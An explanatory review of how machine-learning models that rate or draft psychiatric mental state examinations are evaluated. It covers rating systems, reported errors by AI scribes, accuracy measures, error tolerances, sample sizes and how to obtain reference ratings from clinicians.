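# Robustness testing of machine-learning models for mental state examination in psychiatry

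## What a mental state examination records and which models automate it

A mental state examination (MSE) is a clinician's structured description of how a patient appears, behaves, speaks, feels, thinks and perceives during an interview. Psychiatrists use it together with the patient's history to diagnose the patient and choose a treatment. The MSE differs from the Mini-Mental State Examination, a brief screening test for dementia. Most clinicians write the MSE as free text under standard headings.

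Machine-learning systems now do parts of this work. Some extract findings from clinicians' notes, others rate interview transcripts or recordings, and newer ones draft the note itself. Here, "MSE model" means any system that produces or extracts such findings. To test an MSE model's robustness, an evaluator changes something that should not affect the rating, such as the microphone, the phrasing of an instruction or the hospital, and checks whether the rating and its accuracy stay the same. The changes worth testing depend on what the examination records and how much of that the model receives.

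### The domains and their evidence

The table gives one example finding for each domain, with the kind of evidence behind it.

| Domain | Example finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Dirty clothes, marked weight loss | Clinician observes |
| Behaviour | Motor restlessness: the patient cannot stay seated | Clinician observes |
| Speech | Slow, quiet speech with long pauses before answers | Clinician hears |
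| Mood | "I have felt empty for weeks" | Patient reports |
| Affect | Blunted affect: face and voice hardly change while the patient describes a loss | Clinician observes |
| Thought form | Incoherence: the sentences do not connect | Clinician infers from speech |
| Thought content | Certainty that the neighbours are poisoning the water | Patient reports, clinician judges |
| Perception | A voice that comments on what the patient does | Patient reports |
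| Cognition | The patient recalls one of three words after ten minutes | Clinician tests |
| Insight | The patient explains the voice by a hidden transmitter and rules out illness | Clinician infers |
| Judgement | The patient plans to spend all savings on a scheme with no prospects | Clinician infers |

Textbooks do not fully agree on how to define mood and affect, but mood commonly means the state the patient describes, and affect means the emotion the clinician sees and hears. A patient can report despair with a lively face, so a model that reads only the words may get the mood right but have no evidence for rating affect. To identify a delusion, the clinician must decide whether a belief the patient states is false, unshakeable and out of keeping with the patient's background. Clinicians cannot observe insight or the form of thought directly, and these ratings depend most on the clinician's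 training.

### How description becomes a rating

Free text is hard to compare between clinicians or over time, so psychiatrists in German-speaking countries usually use the AMDP system, named after the Association for Methodology and Documentation in Psychiatry. Its origins go back to the 1950s, when the first psychotropic drugs appeared and clinicians needed a reliable way to record how patients changed under treatment. *Comprehensive Psychopathological Assessment* (Stieglitz, Haug et al., 2017) describes the system's 100 psychopathological items. Another 40 items cover bodily symptoms. Each item in the manual has a definition, examples, notes on rating and a list of similar symptoms to rule out.

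Item 34, delusional perception, shows how precise the definitions are. The patient perceives something real and gives it an abnormal meaning, for no rational or emotional reason that others could understand. In one of the manual's examples, a patient sees a dog lift its paw in the park and takes this as a divine revelation. The item is rated mild if this happens once in the assessment period, and severe if it happens more than three times and dominates the patient's whole experience.

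The working group also assigned each item a source of evidence. Hallucinations require the patient's own account. Incoherence and invented words require an observer, since the patient is often unaware of them; the system has no separate class for inference. For lack of drive, either source is enough. The clinician then goes through four decisions:

1. Is it possible to examine the item at all? If a patient refuses to speak, nobody can ask about hallucinations.
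2. Did the interview yield enough information about it?
3. Is the symptom present or absent?
4. If it is present, is it mild, moderate or severe?

A "no" at step 1 or 2 leads to the rating "not assessable", so a model needs as much information to rate a symptom "absent" as to rate it "present". Stieglitz and colleagues give the example of an admission note for a woman with delusions of persecution and verbal hallucinations. The note covers 19 of the 100 items. For the other 81, a reader cannot tell whether the clinician checked and found nothing or never checked. In the experience of Stieglitz and colleagues, the clinician usually never checked. A model that rates every omitted item "absent" therefore records findings that the note does not support.

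Clinics also adapt the scale. The treatment framework in *Enhancing mental health care* adds a level for "questionable" symptoms, below mild. A model that can assign only the original levels would have to rate such symptoms one level too high or too low.

Outside the German-speaking countries, the best-known counterpart is the Present State Examination (PSE), which now forms the core of the World Health Organization's Schedules for Clinical Assessment in Neuropsychiatry (SCAN). The PSE is a semi-structured interview in which the clinician covers set topics and follows up freely. Part I deals with anxiety, mood and other neurotic features, and Part II mainly with psychotic and cognitive ones, according to McGill University's *Schedule for Clinical Assessment in Neuropsychiatry (SCAN)*. The ratings are based on a glossary that distinguishes each symptom from similar ones, a principle that *SCAN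 (Schedules for Clinical Assessment in Neuropsychiatry) and the PSE* traces back to work in the late 1950s. Rehman (2011) notes in *Schedules for clinical assessment in neuropsychiatry* that only clinicians with specific training should use the interview.

Expert SCAN interviews cost too much for large population surveys, so the University of Leicester's doctoral project *Training AI to perform semi-structured psychopathology assessments of common mental health symptoms* aims to train a model on stored SCAN answers and their expert ratings. An attempt in the 1990s with expert systems, an older form of AI, did not produce reliable ratings.

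### Extraction from written notes

The oldest kind of MSE model takes a clinician's text and returns a list of coded findings. Madan, Zimmer and colleagues built one for the MSE sections of discharge summaries from the university hospital in Aachen (*Deep Learning-based detection of psychiatric attributes from German mental health records*, 2022). A medical expert annotated 150 of these texts, and a board-certified psychiatrist checked the annotations. The team trained the model on 100 texts and tested it on the other 50.

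The system first uses GermanBERT, a neural network trained on general German text, to mark three types of phrase: the function under assessment (such as "concentration"), a normal assessment of it, and a pathological one (such as "reduced"). A dictionary then links each pair of function and pathological assessment to an AMDP term, so "concentration" plus "reduced" becomes item 10, disturbance of concentration. Madan and colleagues chose a dictionary because they had too few AMDP labels to train a second network. They filled it with the phrases from the training texts and the names of the AMDP items, and allowed near matches.

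On the 50 test texts, the first stage reached an F1 score of 86% for both normal and pathological assessments and 89% for the functions. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's findings that are right, and recall, the share of the true findings that it detects. For the AMDP terms, precision was 90%, recall 92% and F1 91%. The team then ran the system on another 510 texts, which had no labels and so could not be used to measure accuracy. The system found 2,197 AMDP entries but only 44 different ones, mostly about mood, drive and concentration. This suggests that clinicians in Aachen, like the one who wrote the admission note above, write about a limited part of the examination.

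The evidence from Madan and colleagues supports the claim that their model works on unseen texts from the hospital that supplied the training texts, which is narrower than their description of it as "quite generalizable and robust". The dictionary contains that hospital's phrasing, so the model could fail at a clinic that words its notes differently, even if the patients were the same. The team planned a test with documents from several centres and left the severity of symptoms for later work. Extraction has since moved to larger models. *Two-Stage Extraction of Clinical Course Information From Psychiatric Discharge Summaries* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) uses fine-tuned large language models, the type of system behind current chatbots, to recover the course of an illness.

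A model that extracts findings from clinical notes can only recover what the clinician wrote, whatever technique it uses. If the clinician overlooked a delusion, the model's output will omit it too, even if the extraction is perfect.

### Transcripts, recordings and drafts

A model that rates transcripts has to make the clinical judgement itself. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models the transcripts of three interviews in which a trained actor portrayed depression, mania and schizophrenia. The models rated all 100 AMDP items as absent, present or not assessable. For comparison, 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers, rated the interviews from video. The study scored both groups against a reference rating agreed on by three senior psychiatrists.

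The best setup, GPT-5.1 with a majority vote over three runs, matched the reference on 72% of the items, compared with a mean of 68% for the clinicians. Lenz and colleagues treat the 72% as an upper bound because the study used only three interviews and one actor, and because they chose the best of many setups after seeing the results.

An average over 100 items hides GPT-5.1's weakness on the nine that a clinician must see or hear to rate, such as blunted affect and motor restlessness. The model marked these "not assessable" in 17 of 27 cases, which is defensible from a transcript but leaves the item unrated. In the schizophrenia interview, it got none of the nine right.

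Models could in principle automate parts of the mental state examination (MSE) from voice and video recordings. Software would compute features such as pitch, pauses or facial movement, and a suitable output would be an MSE item such as slowed speech. Much of the published work predicts something else. Weber, Weber and Lopez Alcaraz (2025), in *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning*, combined sound, words and computed speech features from 189 interviews to predict whether a person scored above 10 on the PHQ-8, a self-report depression questionnaire. The language models in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) screen interviews for depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. Neither system is an MSE model in the strict sense, because both produce a label for the whole person. A clinician cannot check such a label against a single observation,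 and two patients with the same diagnosis may share few findings.

Drafting systems turn an interview recording into text for the patient's file. Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, tested a smartphone application on six simulated admission interviews in Berlin. The application transcribes the conversation, uses GPT-4 (now several generations old) to condense it in segments of about five minutes, and fills in a template. Two psychiatrically trained raters checked its reports and the human interviewers' reports against the audio. The application made no errors in family history, but in psychopathology, the part that corresponds to the MSE, its F1 score was 0.50, compared with 0.94 for the human reports.

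It also filled in psychomotor findings, which nobody can hear on an audio recording, and often got them wrong. GPT-5.1 in the study by Lenz and colleagues mostly did not rate such items. The difference may come from the model, the instructions or the template, but two studies are not enough to tell which. An invented finding is a worse error than a missing rating because someone reading the file could mistake it for an observation.

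### Sensitivity, specificity, AUC and calibration

This example uses ten invented cases to define the usual measures. A model estimates the probability of delusions from each transcript, and the evaluator counts 0.5 or higher as "present".

| Case | Reference rating | Model's probability | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Present | 0.9 | Present |
| B | Present | 0.8 | Present |
| C | Present | 0.6 | Present |
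| D | Present | 0.3 | Absent |
| E | Absent | 0.7 | Present |
| F | Absent | 0.4 | Absent |
| G | Absent | 0.2 | Absent |
| H | Absent | 0.2 | Absent |
| I | Absent | 0.1 | Absent |
| J | Absent | 0.1 | Absent |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of patients with the finding whom the model rates "present", here three of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of patients without the finding whom the model rates "absent", here five of six, or 83%. Both depend on the cut-off. At 0.25, the model would also correctly rate case D "present", raising sensitivity to 100%, but it would wrongly rate case F "present", lowering specificity to 67%.

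The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher value than a randomly chosen patient without it, so it does not depend on a cut-off. Pairing each patient with delusions in the table with each patient without them gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. Cases A and B have higher values than all six patients without delusions, C has a higher value than five of them, and D than four. The patient with delusions therefore has the higher value in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.88. A model that assigned values at random would have an AUC of 0.5 on average.

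Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. The four cases at or above 0.5 have an average probability of 0.75, and three of the four patients (0.75) have delusions. The other six cases have an average probability of 0.22, and one of the six patients (0.17) has delusions. The probabilities and frequencies are close, but a real test of calibration needs far more than ten cases.

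One of these measures can change while another does not. Suppose a software update halves every probability in the table. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.88. But no probability reaches 0.5 any more, so sensitivity drops to zero, and the predicted risks for cases A to C are now far too low. An evaluator who reported only the AUC would wrongly conclude that the model was stable.

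Averages over patients can mislead too. Weber and colleagues report an AUC of 0.88 and an average calibration error of 0.04 on 47 test interviews, but sensitivity was 1.0 for men and 0.14 for women. These rates are consistent with the model identifying all of seven depressed men and one of seven depressed women. That is too few people to establish the size of the gap, but a gap this wide would rule out using the model on women until someone had explained it.

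Lenz and colleagues count "not assessable" as a third rating alongside "present" and "absent". Because three ratings don't fit into a table with two outcomes, the study reports plain accuracy, the share of items on which the rating matches the reference. Dropping the "not assessable" items would have hidden how the clinicians and GPT-5.1 erred. The clinicians' most frequent rating was wrong on 69 items, and on 44 of these it was "present" or "absent" although the panel had found the item not assessable. GPT-5.1 made 84 errors, and in the largest group, 28 items, it rated an item "not assessable" that the panel had rated "absent".

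### What robustness adds, and what a test may vary

Accuracy is agreement with the reference rating under one set of conditions. Repeatability means that the same input gives the same rating when the evaluator runs the model again. Robustness concerns changed conditions, such as another microphone, another clinic or a reworded transcript. Validity means that the rating measures the finding it is named after. A model could predict PHQ-8 scores accurately in every clinic and still not measure affect, because the questionnaire records what people report about themselves.

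A model can be consistently wrong. If it rated delusions "absent" in all ten cases above, its ratings would be perfectly repeatable, and changing the microphone or wording would not affect them. Its accuracy would be 60% and its sensitivity zero. Robustness results are therefore informative only alongside accuracy for the same item. The reference ratings can also be wrong, since clinicians often disagree about them.

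In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 publications and found that researchers use "robustness" for eight different things. An evaluator can start from these eight when listing conditions to vary. The examples in the right-hand column apply each one to the MSE.

| Concept | What varies | Example in an MSE model |
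|---|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | Noise or errors that arise while someone records or processes the input | Speech recognition drops letters when a patient spells a word backwards, and intact concentration looks impaired |
| Missing data | Part of the input is unavailable | The interview took place by telephone, so there is no evidence on motor restlessness |
| Label noise | Uncertainty in the ratings used for training | Two clinicians disagree about blunted affect and the training data keep only one opinion |
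| Imbalanced data | Some outcomes are much rarer than others | Most training notes mention low mood and very few mention mannerisms |
| Feature extraction and selection | The measurements the model relies on and how stable they are | The software's pitch estimate shifts with the distance to the microphone |
| Model specification and learning | Choices in selecting, setting up and training the model | The developer retrains the model with other settings, or rewrites its prompt |
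| External data and domain shift | Other patients, care settings or types of data | A model trained on inpatient discharge summaries reads notes from an outpatient clinic |
| Adversarial attacks | Someone alters the input on purpose to change the result | A reworded note still conveys suicidal thoughts to a human reader, but the model misses them |

In one of the Berlin interviews, a patient correctly spelled "radio" backwards, but the automatic transcript got only three of the five letters right.

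Missing data has a different pass criterion from the other rows. When the evaluator removes the video from a recording, the model passes only if it changes its rating of motor restlessness to "not assessable", because the evidence for that rating has gone. When a transcript is reworded with the same content, the rating should stay the same. An evaluator has to write down the expected answer for each change before running the test.

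The list comes from medicine as a whole. Of the 526 combinations of specialty, model, data and concept that Balendran and colleagues counted, only 15 (2.9%) came from psychiatry. Images were the most common type of data, and only one study tried adversarial changes on clinical notes. A testing method's success on X-rays is weak evidence that it will work on interviews, where a single "not" can reverse a finding.

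The rows also differ in who can run the test. A hospital that has bought a finished model can degrade the input, withhold parts of it, try any settings the vendor leaves open, run the model on its own patients and feed it deliberately altered notes. Label noise and imbalance are in the training data, and the choice of features is usually built into the product, so the hospital depends on the developer to test those three and should ask for the results before it signs a contract.

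## How a wrong rating harms patients, and how much error to allow

Before testing a model, an evaluator has to decide how many wrong ratings to allow, which depends on what clinicians do with each rating. A wrong rating for suicidal thoughts can change whether they send a patient home that night, while one for mannerisms may change nothing.

### From a wrong rating to a decision

Suppose a patient in an emergency department says her family would be better off without her, and the model rates suicidal thoughts "absent" because she never mentioned suicide. The doctor on the next shift reads the draft, sees no reason to ask again and discharges her without a safety plan.

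A misleading phrase can have the same effect as a wrong rating. Roth and Ayers (2026), in *AI scribe functions in psychiatric practice*, point out that "patient denies suicidal ideation" implies that someone asked directly and the patient clearly said no, whereas "does not endorse" leaves open whether anyone asked. They expect AI scribes, which draft notes from a recording of the visit, to leave out suicidality if nobody talked about it. The clinician then has to notice the omission, which may be harder than spotting an error.

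A missed psychotic symptom can delay treatment. A man who hears voices may talk only about poor sleep and low mood. If the model rates hallucinations "absent" when nobody asked about them, his doctor may treat him for depression alone and learn of the voices months later.

A model can also rate a true statement as a delusion. A patient who says her neighbours are watching her may be in a real dispute with them. Once her file contains "delusions of persecution: present", a clinician may prescribe an antipsychotic she does not need, or cite the entry as a reason to detain her.

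Any of these errors can stay in the patient's record after the visit. Clinicians copy earlier findings into new notes, and an extraction model would count each copy as another finding. After a few visits, the file may contain several matching entries that all come from one mistake.

An error can spread from one part of a draft to another. Roth and Ayers describe a patient with worsening depression whose slowed movements a psychiatrist would have noticed. The scribe infers "normal psychomotor activity" from the patient's coherent answers, then drafts a matching plan for outpatient treatment. Because the finding and the plan agree, the psychiatrist may accept both. The error would be exposed only by comparing the draft with what the psychiatrist saw, which was not available to the scribe.

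### Documented errors and documented harm

There is much better evidence that AI-drafted notes contain errors than that these errors harm patients. Roth and Ayers's case is hypothetical, and they say nobody has tested their claims about how psychiatrists review drafts. *PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) lists misdiagnosis, delayed treatment, undetected suicide risk and wrong medication as possible harms. Its questions come from textbooks and casebooks, so it cannot show how often such harms occur.

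*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), a report by the Auditor General of Ontario, shows how common the errors were in Canadian procurement tests. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave all vendors the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes. Of the 20 systems it approved, 17 missed key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one consultation, and six did so in both. Nine invented content, including anxiety that nobody had discussed, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. These results may be too favourable, because vendors produced the notes offline and could have run each recording several times. The patients were simulated, so the errors could not harm anyone.

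False entries have also occurred in practice. In 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to the social care advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026). One social worker reported an AI summary that indicated suicidal thoughts the client had never mentioned, according to the British charity CARE (2026). This is one person's account from outside psychiatry, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often.

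*Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues, 2026) examines a related task, rewriting psychiatric notes in language for patients. The study used GPT-3.5 Turbo, now several generations old, to rewrite 63 notes, with a prompt to include only information that the note stated explicitly. In one case, the model changed "No suicidality" to say that the patient expressed no suicidal thoughts, which leaves out intentions and behaviour. In another, it rendered "n3", a package size, as three times a day.

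Three psychiatrists counted 134 errors in a random sample of 20 notes and found speculation in 19 of them. Their agreement was only 0.64, where 1 is perfect, so the counts are rough. The study used anonymised notes outside patient care, and newer models may make fewer errors.

Only Castro, McCoy and colleagues looked at what clinicians did after the visit. In *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026), they compared notes from annual primary care visits with an AI scribe, a human scribe or no scribe. The sample covered more than 20,000 visits, about a quarter of them with an AI scribe, according to *AI hears more but does less in primary care*. Notes from AI scribes contained more psychiatric symptoms, but patients at those visits were less likely to receive a diagnosis or treatment.

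*AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment*, in Psychiatric News, reports a retrospective comparison, which cannot establish that scribes reduce diagnosis and treatment, although the title implies that they do. Doctors who use scribes may differ from those who do not, and scribes may record mild complaints that need no treatment. The researchers suggest that automation could make clinicians less active, a form of over-reliance. Even if they are right, less treatment does not always mean worse care.

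None of these studies traced an injury to an AI-drafted finding, but this is weak reassurance because none was set up to detect one. Such injuries would also be hard to trace because, as Roth and Ayers note, readers of the record cannot tell which findings a clinician observed and which the software generated. A hospital investigating a suicide may therefore be unable to establish where a wrong entry came from.

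### The same model in two clinics

Sensitivity and specificity are easier to judge when converted to numbers of patients. Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients for suicidal thoughts in each of two clinics, and 50 patients (5%) in each clinic have such thoughts. In the first clinic, sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 90%, so the model misses 10 of the 50 patients with suicidal thoughts and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 without them. In the second, new clinic, sensitivity falls to 60% and specificity to 84%, so the model misses 20 patients and wrongly flags 152.

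| Result per 1,000 patients | First clinic | New clinic |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms: "present", and the patient has suicidal thoughts | 40 | 30 |
| Misses: "absent", but the patient has suicidal thoughts | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms: "present", but the patient has none | 95 | 152 |
| Correct "absent" ratings | 855 | 798 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 30% | 16% |

The model misses twice as many patients in the new clinic, and staff there have to check 182 alarms instead of 135 to find fewer patients. Accuracy drops only from 89.5% to 82.8%, which makes the change look much less serious. Rating every patient "absent" would give an accuracy of 95%.

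The share of correct alarms can also fall because the finding is rarer, even if the model performs as well as before. At a prevalence of 1%, the first clinic's sensitivity and specificity would produce 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, so only about 7% of alarms would be right. To tell whether the model is worse or the finding is rarer, an evaluator has to measure sensitivity and specificity in each clinic.

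### "Absent" and "not assessable"

The model in this example can answer only "present" or "absent". If it could also answer "not assessable", it might flag some of the patients it now misses. The next clinician would then know to ask about the item, whereas a rating of "absent" gives them a reason not to. The extra rating protects the patient only if someone does ask, rather than reading "not assessable" as "nothing found".

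Asking patients again takes time. Suppose the model in the first clinic changes 300 of its 865 "absent" ratings to "not assessable", and these include eight of the ten misses. At five minutes per patient, clinicians would spend 25 hours asking all 300 and would find eight people with suicidal thoughts. Most clinics would accept spending that much time to find suicidal thoughts, but not to find mannerisms. If the model rated everyone "not assessable", it would miss nobody, but clinicians would have to do the whole examination themselves.

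In the study by Lenz and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave about nine overcautious "not assessable" ratings per interview. Each would send a clinician back to a question that the interview had already answered. Clinicians who see many needless flags may start to ignore the few that matter as well.

Frequent "not assessable" ratings can also hide a loss of performance. If a poor microphone leads a model to leave half the items unrated, its accuracy on the other half may stay high. An evaluator should therefore report the share of "not assessable" ratings next to the accuracy on the remaining items, before and after each change.

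### Turning harms into test limits

To set a limit, a clinic first decides how often a wrong rating may reach a decision without anyone correcting it. It then estimates what share of such errors clinicians would catch. The highest error rate it can tolerate from the model is

tolerable rate of uncorrected errors ÷ share of errors that nobody catches.

For example, a clinic may accept that 0.5% of patients with suicidal thoughts leave with an uncorrected "absent" rating. If clinicians catch half of the model's wrong "absent" ratings, the model can miss up to 0.5% ÷ 0.5 = 1% of these patients.

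The table applies this calculation to several items. The limit for uncorrected errors is 0.5% where the harm is critical (possible death or loss of liberty) and 2% where it is serious. All the figures are illustrative, and each service has to set its own with its clinicians and, ideally, its patients. The rate for a false "absent" is a share of the patients who have the finding, while the rate for a false "present" is a share of those who do not.

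| Item | Wrong rating | Consequence | Severity | Chance that someone catches it | Highest tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | "Absent", but the patient has them | Discharge without a safety plan | Critical | 50% | 1% |
| Suicidal thoughts | "Present", but the patient has none | Needless observation or admission | Serious | 75% | 8% |
| Delusions | "Absent", but the patient has them | Treatment starts late | Serious | 50% | 4% |
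| Delusions | "Present", but the belief is true | Needless medication or detention | Critical | 50% | 1% |
| Slowed movement | "Absent", but the patient is slowed | Outpatient plan for severe depression | Serious | 20% | 2.5% |
| Any item | "Not assessable", but the interview settles it | Clinician repeats the question | Minor | Always visible | 20%, depending on staff time |

The model in the first clinic exceeds both error limits for suicidal thoughts. It misses 20% of the patients who have them, against a limit of 1%, and raises false alarms for 10% of those who don't, against a limit of 8%. The clinic could require its clinicians to ask every patient about suicide, whatever the model's rating. If they caught 95% of the misses, the limit on misses would rise to 10%, and the model would still exceed it. The clinic could use the model's alarms as an extra prompt but should not rely on a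 rating of "absent" to rule out suicidal thoughts.

The chance that a clinician catches an error is the least certain number in the table. It falls when clinicians rely too much on the model, and the error limit falls with it. If clinicians caught only 25% of missed suicidal thoughts instead of 50%, the limit would drop from 1% to about 0.7%. A clinic that has not measured this chance should assume it is low.

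Findings that cannot be observed in the input, such as eye contact in an audio recording, need no such estimate. Roth and Ayers advise developers to leave the fields for these findings empty or flag them for the clinician. An evaluator can check this with a few recordings and reject a product that fills the fields in.

Each row needs its own pass mark, because a good result for mood cannot make up for missed suicidal thoughts. Ontario's procurement lacked such minimums. The accuracy of the notes counted for 20 of 530 points, and approval required 371, so a system could score zero on accuracy and still be approved. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended minimum scores and more weight for accuracy, security and bias controls. Supply Ontario agreed to introduce minimums but rejected the change in weights.

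### How many cases a limit requires

A model that fails in 1% of cases has a 61% chance (0.99^50) of handling 50 independent cases without a failure, so a test of that size would usually miss the problem. With 300 cases, the chance drops to 5%. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 cases can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%.

With no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so a limit of 4% requires about 75 cases and a limit of 0.1% about 3,000. A single failure in 300 cases raises the upper limit to 1.6%, and staying below 1% with one failure would require about 475 cases. The evaluator should fix the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good invalidates the 95% confidence level.

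The test cases must be ones where the failure could occur. To test for missed suicidal thoughts, an evaluator needs 300 patients who have them, which at 5% prevalence means assessing about 6,000 consecutive patients. Collecting interviews from a crisis service would be faster, but patients there may talk about suicide more openly, which would make the model's task easier than in the clinic that plans to use it.

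The test cases must also be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one interview show only how the model handles one patient, and 300 interviews by the same clinician mostly show how it handles that clinician's way of asking questions.

The studies in the previous section can reveal common failures, but they are far too small to show that a model meets such limits. Even if the extraction model in Aachen had made no errors in its 50 test texts, the evaluators could have ruled out only error rates above 6%. With no failures in the six Berlin interviews, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 39%.

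### What published studies report

Published research offers little help in setting limits on error. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 201 studies from 2019 to 2024 that used language models to detect mental health conditions in text. The review checked whether the studies discussed bias and clinical usefulness at five stages: choosing the problem, collecting data, defining the outcome, developing the model and using it after deployment.

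Of the 201 studies, 164 (82%) mentioned at least one stage, but only five covered all of them. More than half discussed problems with the data, while 15% considered what happens after deployment. The 82% is generous because Bleuze and colleagues counted any mention, including claims that a system was ready for clinical use.

The studies' methods are a bigger obstacle. Two-thirds used posts from social media and online forums. Only 17 studies (8.5%) stated that trained clinicians had provided the labels, and only nine (4.5%) predicted symptoms or similar details, the output closest to an MSE item. Only 43 (21%) reported demographic information, which is needed to check whether a model works equally well for different groups. No study described a rigorous validation in a realistic clinical setting, and Bleuze and colleagues knew of no system from the review that was used in routine care.

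Studies with at least one medically affiliated author covered a wider range of disorders and more often used clinical interviews or health records. This suggests that clinicians help teams choose better questions and data, although teams with access to patients may just find it easier to recruit clinicians.

One person extracted most of the review's data, and the period it covers ends before most of the evaluations of AI scribes described above. Bleuze and colleagues assume that newer papers would hardly change their conclusions. That may be too pessimistic about methods, since Lenz and colleagues compared ratings of individual items with those of a panel of psychiatrists, but they used three interviews, which is not enough for clinical validation.

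### Where assessment is scarce

Bleuze and colleagues' conclusion that no biased system can be clinically useful is hard to defend where patients would otherwise get no assessment. A model that detects suicidal thoughts in 80% of the men and 60% of the women who have them is unfair, but it may still find more people in both groups than a clinic where nobody asks about such thoughts.

Suppose the first clinic has staff to assess only 50 of its 1,000 patients in depth. If it picked them at random, it would find two or three of the 50 patients who have suicidal thoughts. If it picked them from the model's alarms, it would find about 15, or eight with the new clinic's lower accuracy. A model that meets none of the limits for replacing a clinician's question can still help decide whom to see first.

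This benefit depends on how staff treat the patients the model rates "absent". If staff take that rating as clearance and stop reacting to other warning signs, they may miss more patients than the model finds. Picking patients at random is also a weak comparison. A nurse who asks every patient one direct question might do better than the model with little effort.

Most of the evidence for this case is still missing. Of the studies that Bleuze and colleagues reviewed, 63% cited shortcomings of the existing medical system as a reason for the work, but none tested whether a model made up for them in practice. Evaluations of AI scribes mostly measure time. Roth and Ayers cite a randomised trial in which scribes modestly reduced documentation time but occasionally made clinically significant errors. They also cite a pilot in a British child and adolescent service, which found large time savings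 but did not check the accuracy of the notes. Saving time helps underserved patients only if clinics use that time to assess more of them.

A convincing study would randomly assign clinics with few specialists to use the model or continue as before, ideally with a third group that uses a short questionnaire. The researchers would compare how many patients each group identified correctly, how soon treatment began, and how many patients harmed themselves or had unnecessary treatment. They would also have to follow up patients who received an "absent" rating from the model, because a clinic that checks only flagged patients cannot count the cases the model missed.

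## How to obtain reference ratings from clinicians

An evaluator counts a model's errors by comparing its output with a reference rating. For most items of the mental state examination, clinicians have to provide that rating, because no laboratory test detects symptoms such as delusions. Clinicians disagree, so the evaluator needs several of them and a fixed procedure for choosing the cases, defining the items, training the raters, collecting their ratings independently, measuring agreement, settling disputes and keeping every individual rating.

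### Why one clinician is not enough

In 1971, the psychiatrist R. E. Kendell and his colleagues showed videotaped interviews with eight patients to large audiences of psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles. The two groups diagnosed some of the patients very differently. The Americans used "schizophrenia" much more broadly and applied it to patients whom British psychiatrists would have diagnosed with depression, mania, neurosis or a personality disorder. A model that reproduced the American diagnoses perfectly would therefore have seemed inaccurate when tested against the British ones.

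In *Similarities and Differences in Patient Evaluation by U. S. and U. K. Psychiatrists* (1969), 33 American psychiatrists reported almost twice as many symptoms as eight British ones for the same 23 patients. A standardised interview and common diagnostic criteria can reduce such disagreement; according to *The psychiatric interview*, they minimised the transatlantic differences in diagnosis.

The diagnosis that hospitals already hold for every patient is a poor reference because it may be wrong. In the survey *Attitudes of mental health clinicians toward perceived inaccuracy of a schizophrenia diagnosis* (2018), more than half of the clinicians said they had diagnosed schizophrenia in patients who did not meet the criteria, and about 10% said this happened frequently. These answers cannot be used to estimate how many diagnoses are wrong. Even with a correct diagnosis, the evaluator would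 not know which of the 100 AMDP items were present on the day of the interview.

### Choosing cases and defining items

The cases should come from the kind of clinic that will use the model, and they should include borderline findings and interviews that don't give enough information to rate every item. *Predicting Affect Classification in Mental Status Examination Using Machine Learning* (2019) used five senior psychiatrists' ratings of recorded interviews with 25 patients, all men hospitalized with schizophrenia. Such ratings can show whether a model distinguishes degrees of affect within that group, but not whether it confuses blunted affect with a depressed patient's quietness, or how it rates women.

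Evaluators who add cases to get enough patients with a rare finding should record which cases they added, because the additions change both the share of alarms that are correct and the agreement between raters.

Each item then needs anchors, which describe the criteria for each rating. For blunted affect, an anchor might specify how many topics the patient must discuss without a change in facial expression or voice. It should also specify the period to rate, which evidence counts and when to choose "not assessable".

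Little (1969), in *Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry*, retells a case that shows how clinicians can disagree without anchors. A Latin American trainee found blunted affect, withdrawal and ambivalence in an Anglo-Saxon patient and diagnosed schizophrenia. The senior psychiatrist saw emotional control, tension and a reasonable uncertainty about whether to stay in hospital. They had watched the same behaviour but had different ideas of what is normal.

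The evaluator also has to choose how many severity levels to use. Lenz and colleagues merged "mild", "moderate" and "severe" into "present", as the AMDP manual recommends for diagnosis. Merging levels can raise percent agreement but never lower it, and it hides errors in severity. A clinic that wants to track recovery should keep the levels separate.

### Training and blinding the raters

Raters should practise on interviews that will not be in the test, compare their ratings and discuss the differences. If the discussion exposes an unclear anchor, the evaluator rewrites it and settles the final wording before the test begins. Training of this kind produced good agreement on the Present State Examination. Little reports that the average correlation between trained raters was 0.84 in the 23 sections that covered most of the common symptoms, with only two sections below 0.70. New raters usually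 needed long training and a series of joint interviews with an experienced colleague.

During the test, raters should work alone, without seeing a diagnosis or anyone else's ratings. Little describes an experiment in which Temerlin played 25 psychiatrists a recorded interview with a mentally healthy man, after telling them that two board-certified psychiatrists considered the man "quite psychotic". Fifteen judged him psychotic, and the other ten chose neurosis or a character disorder. In a comparison group that did not hear the suggestion, nobody diagnosed psychosis.

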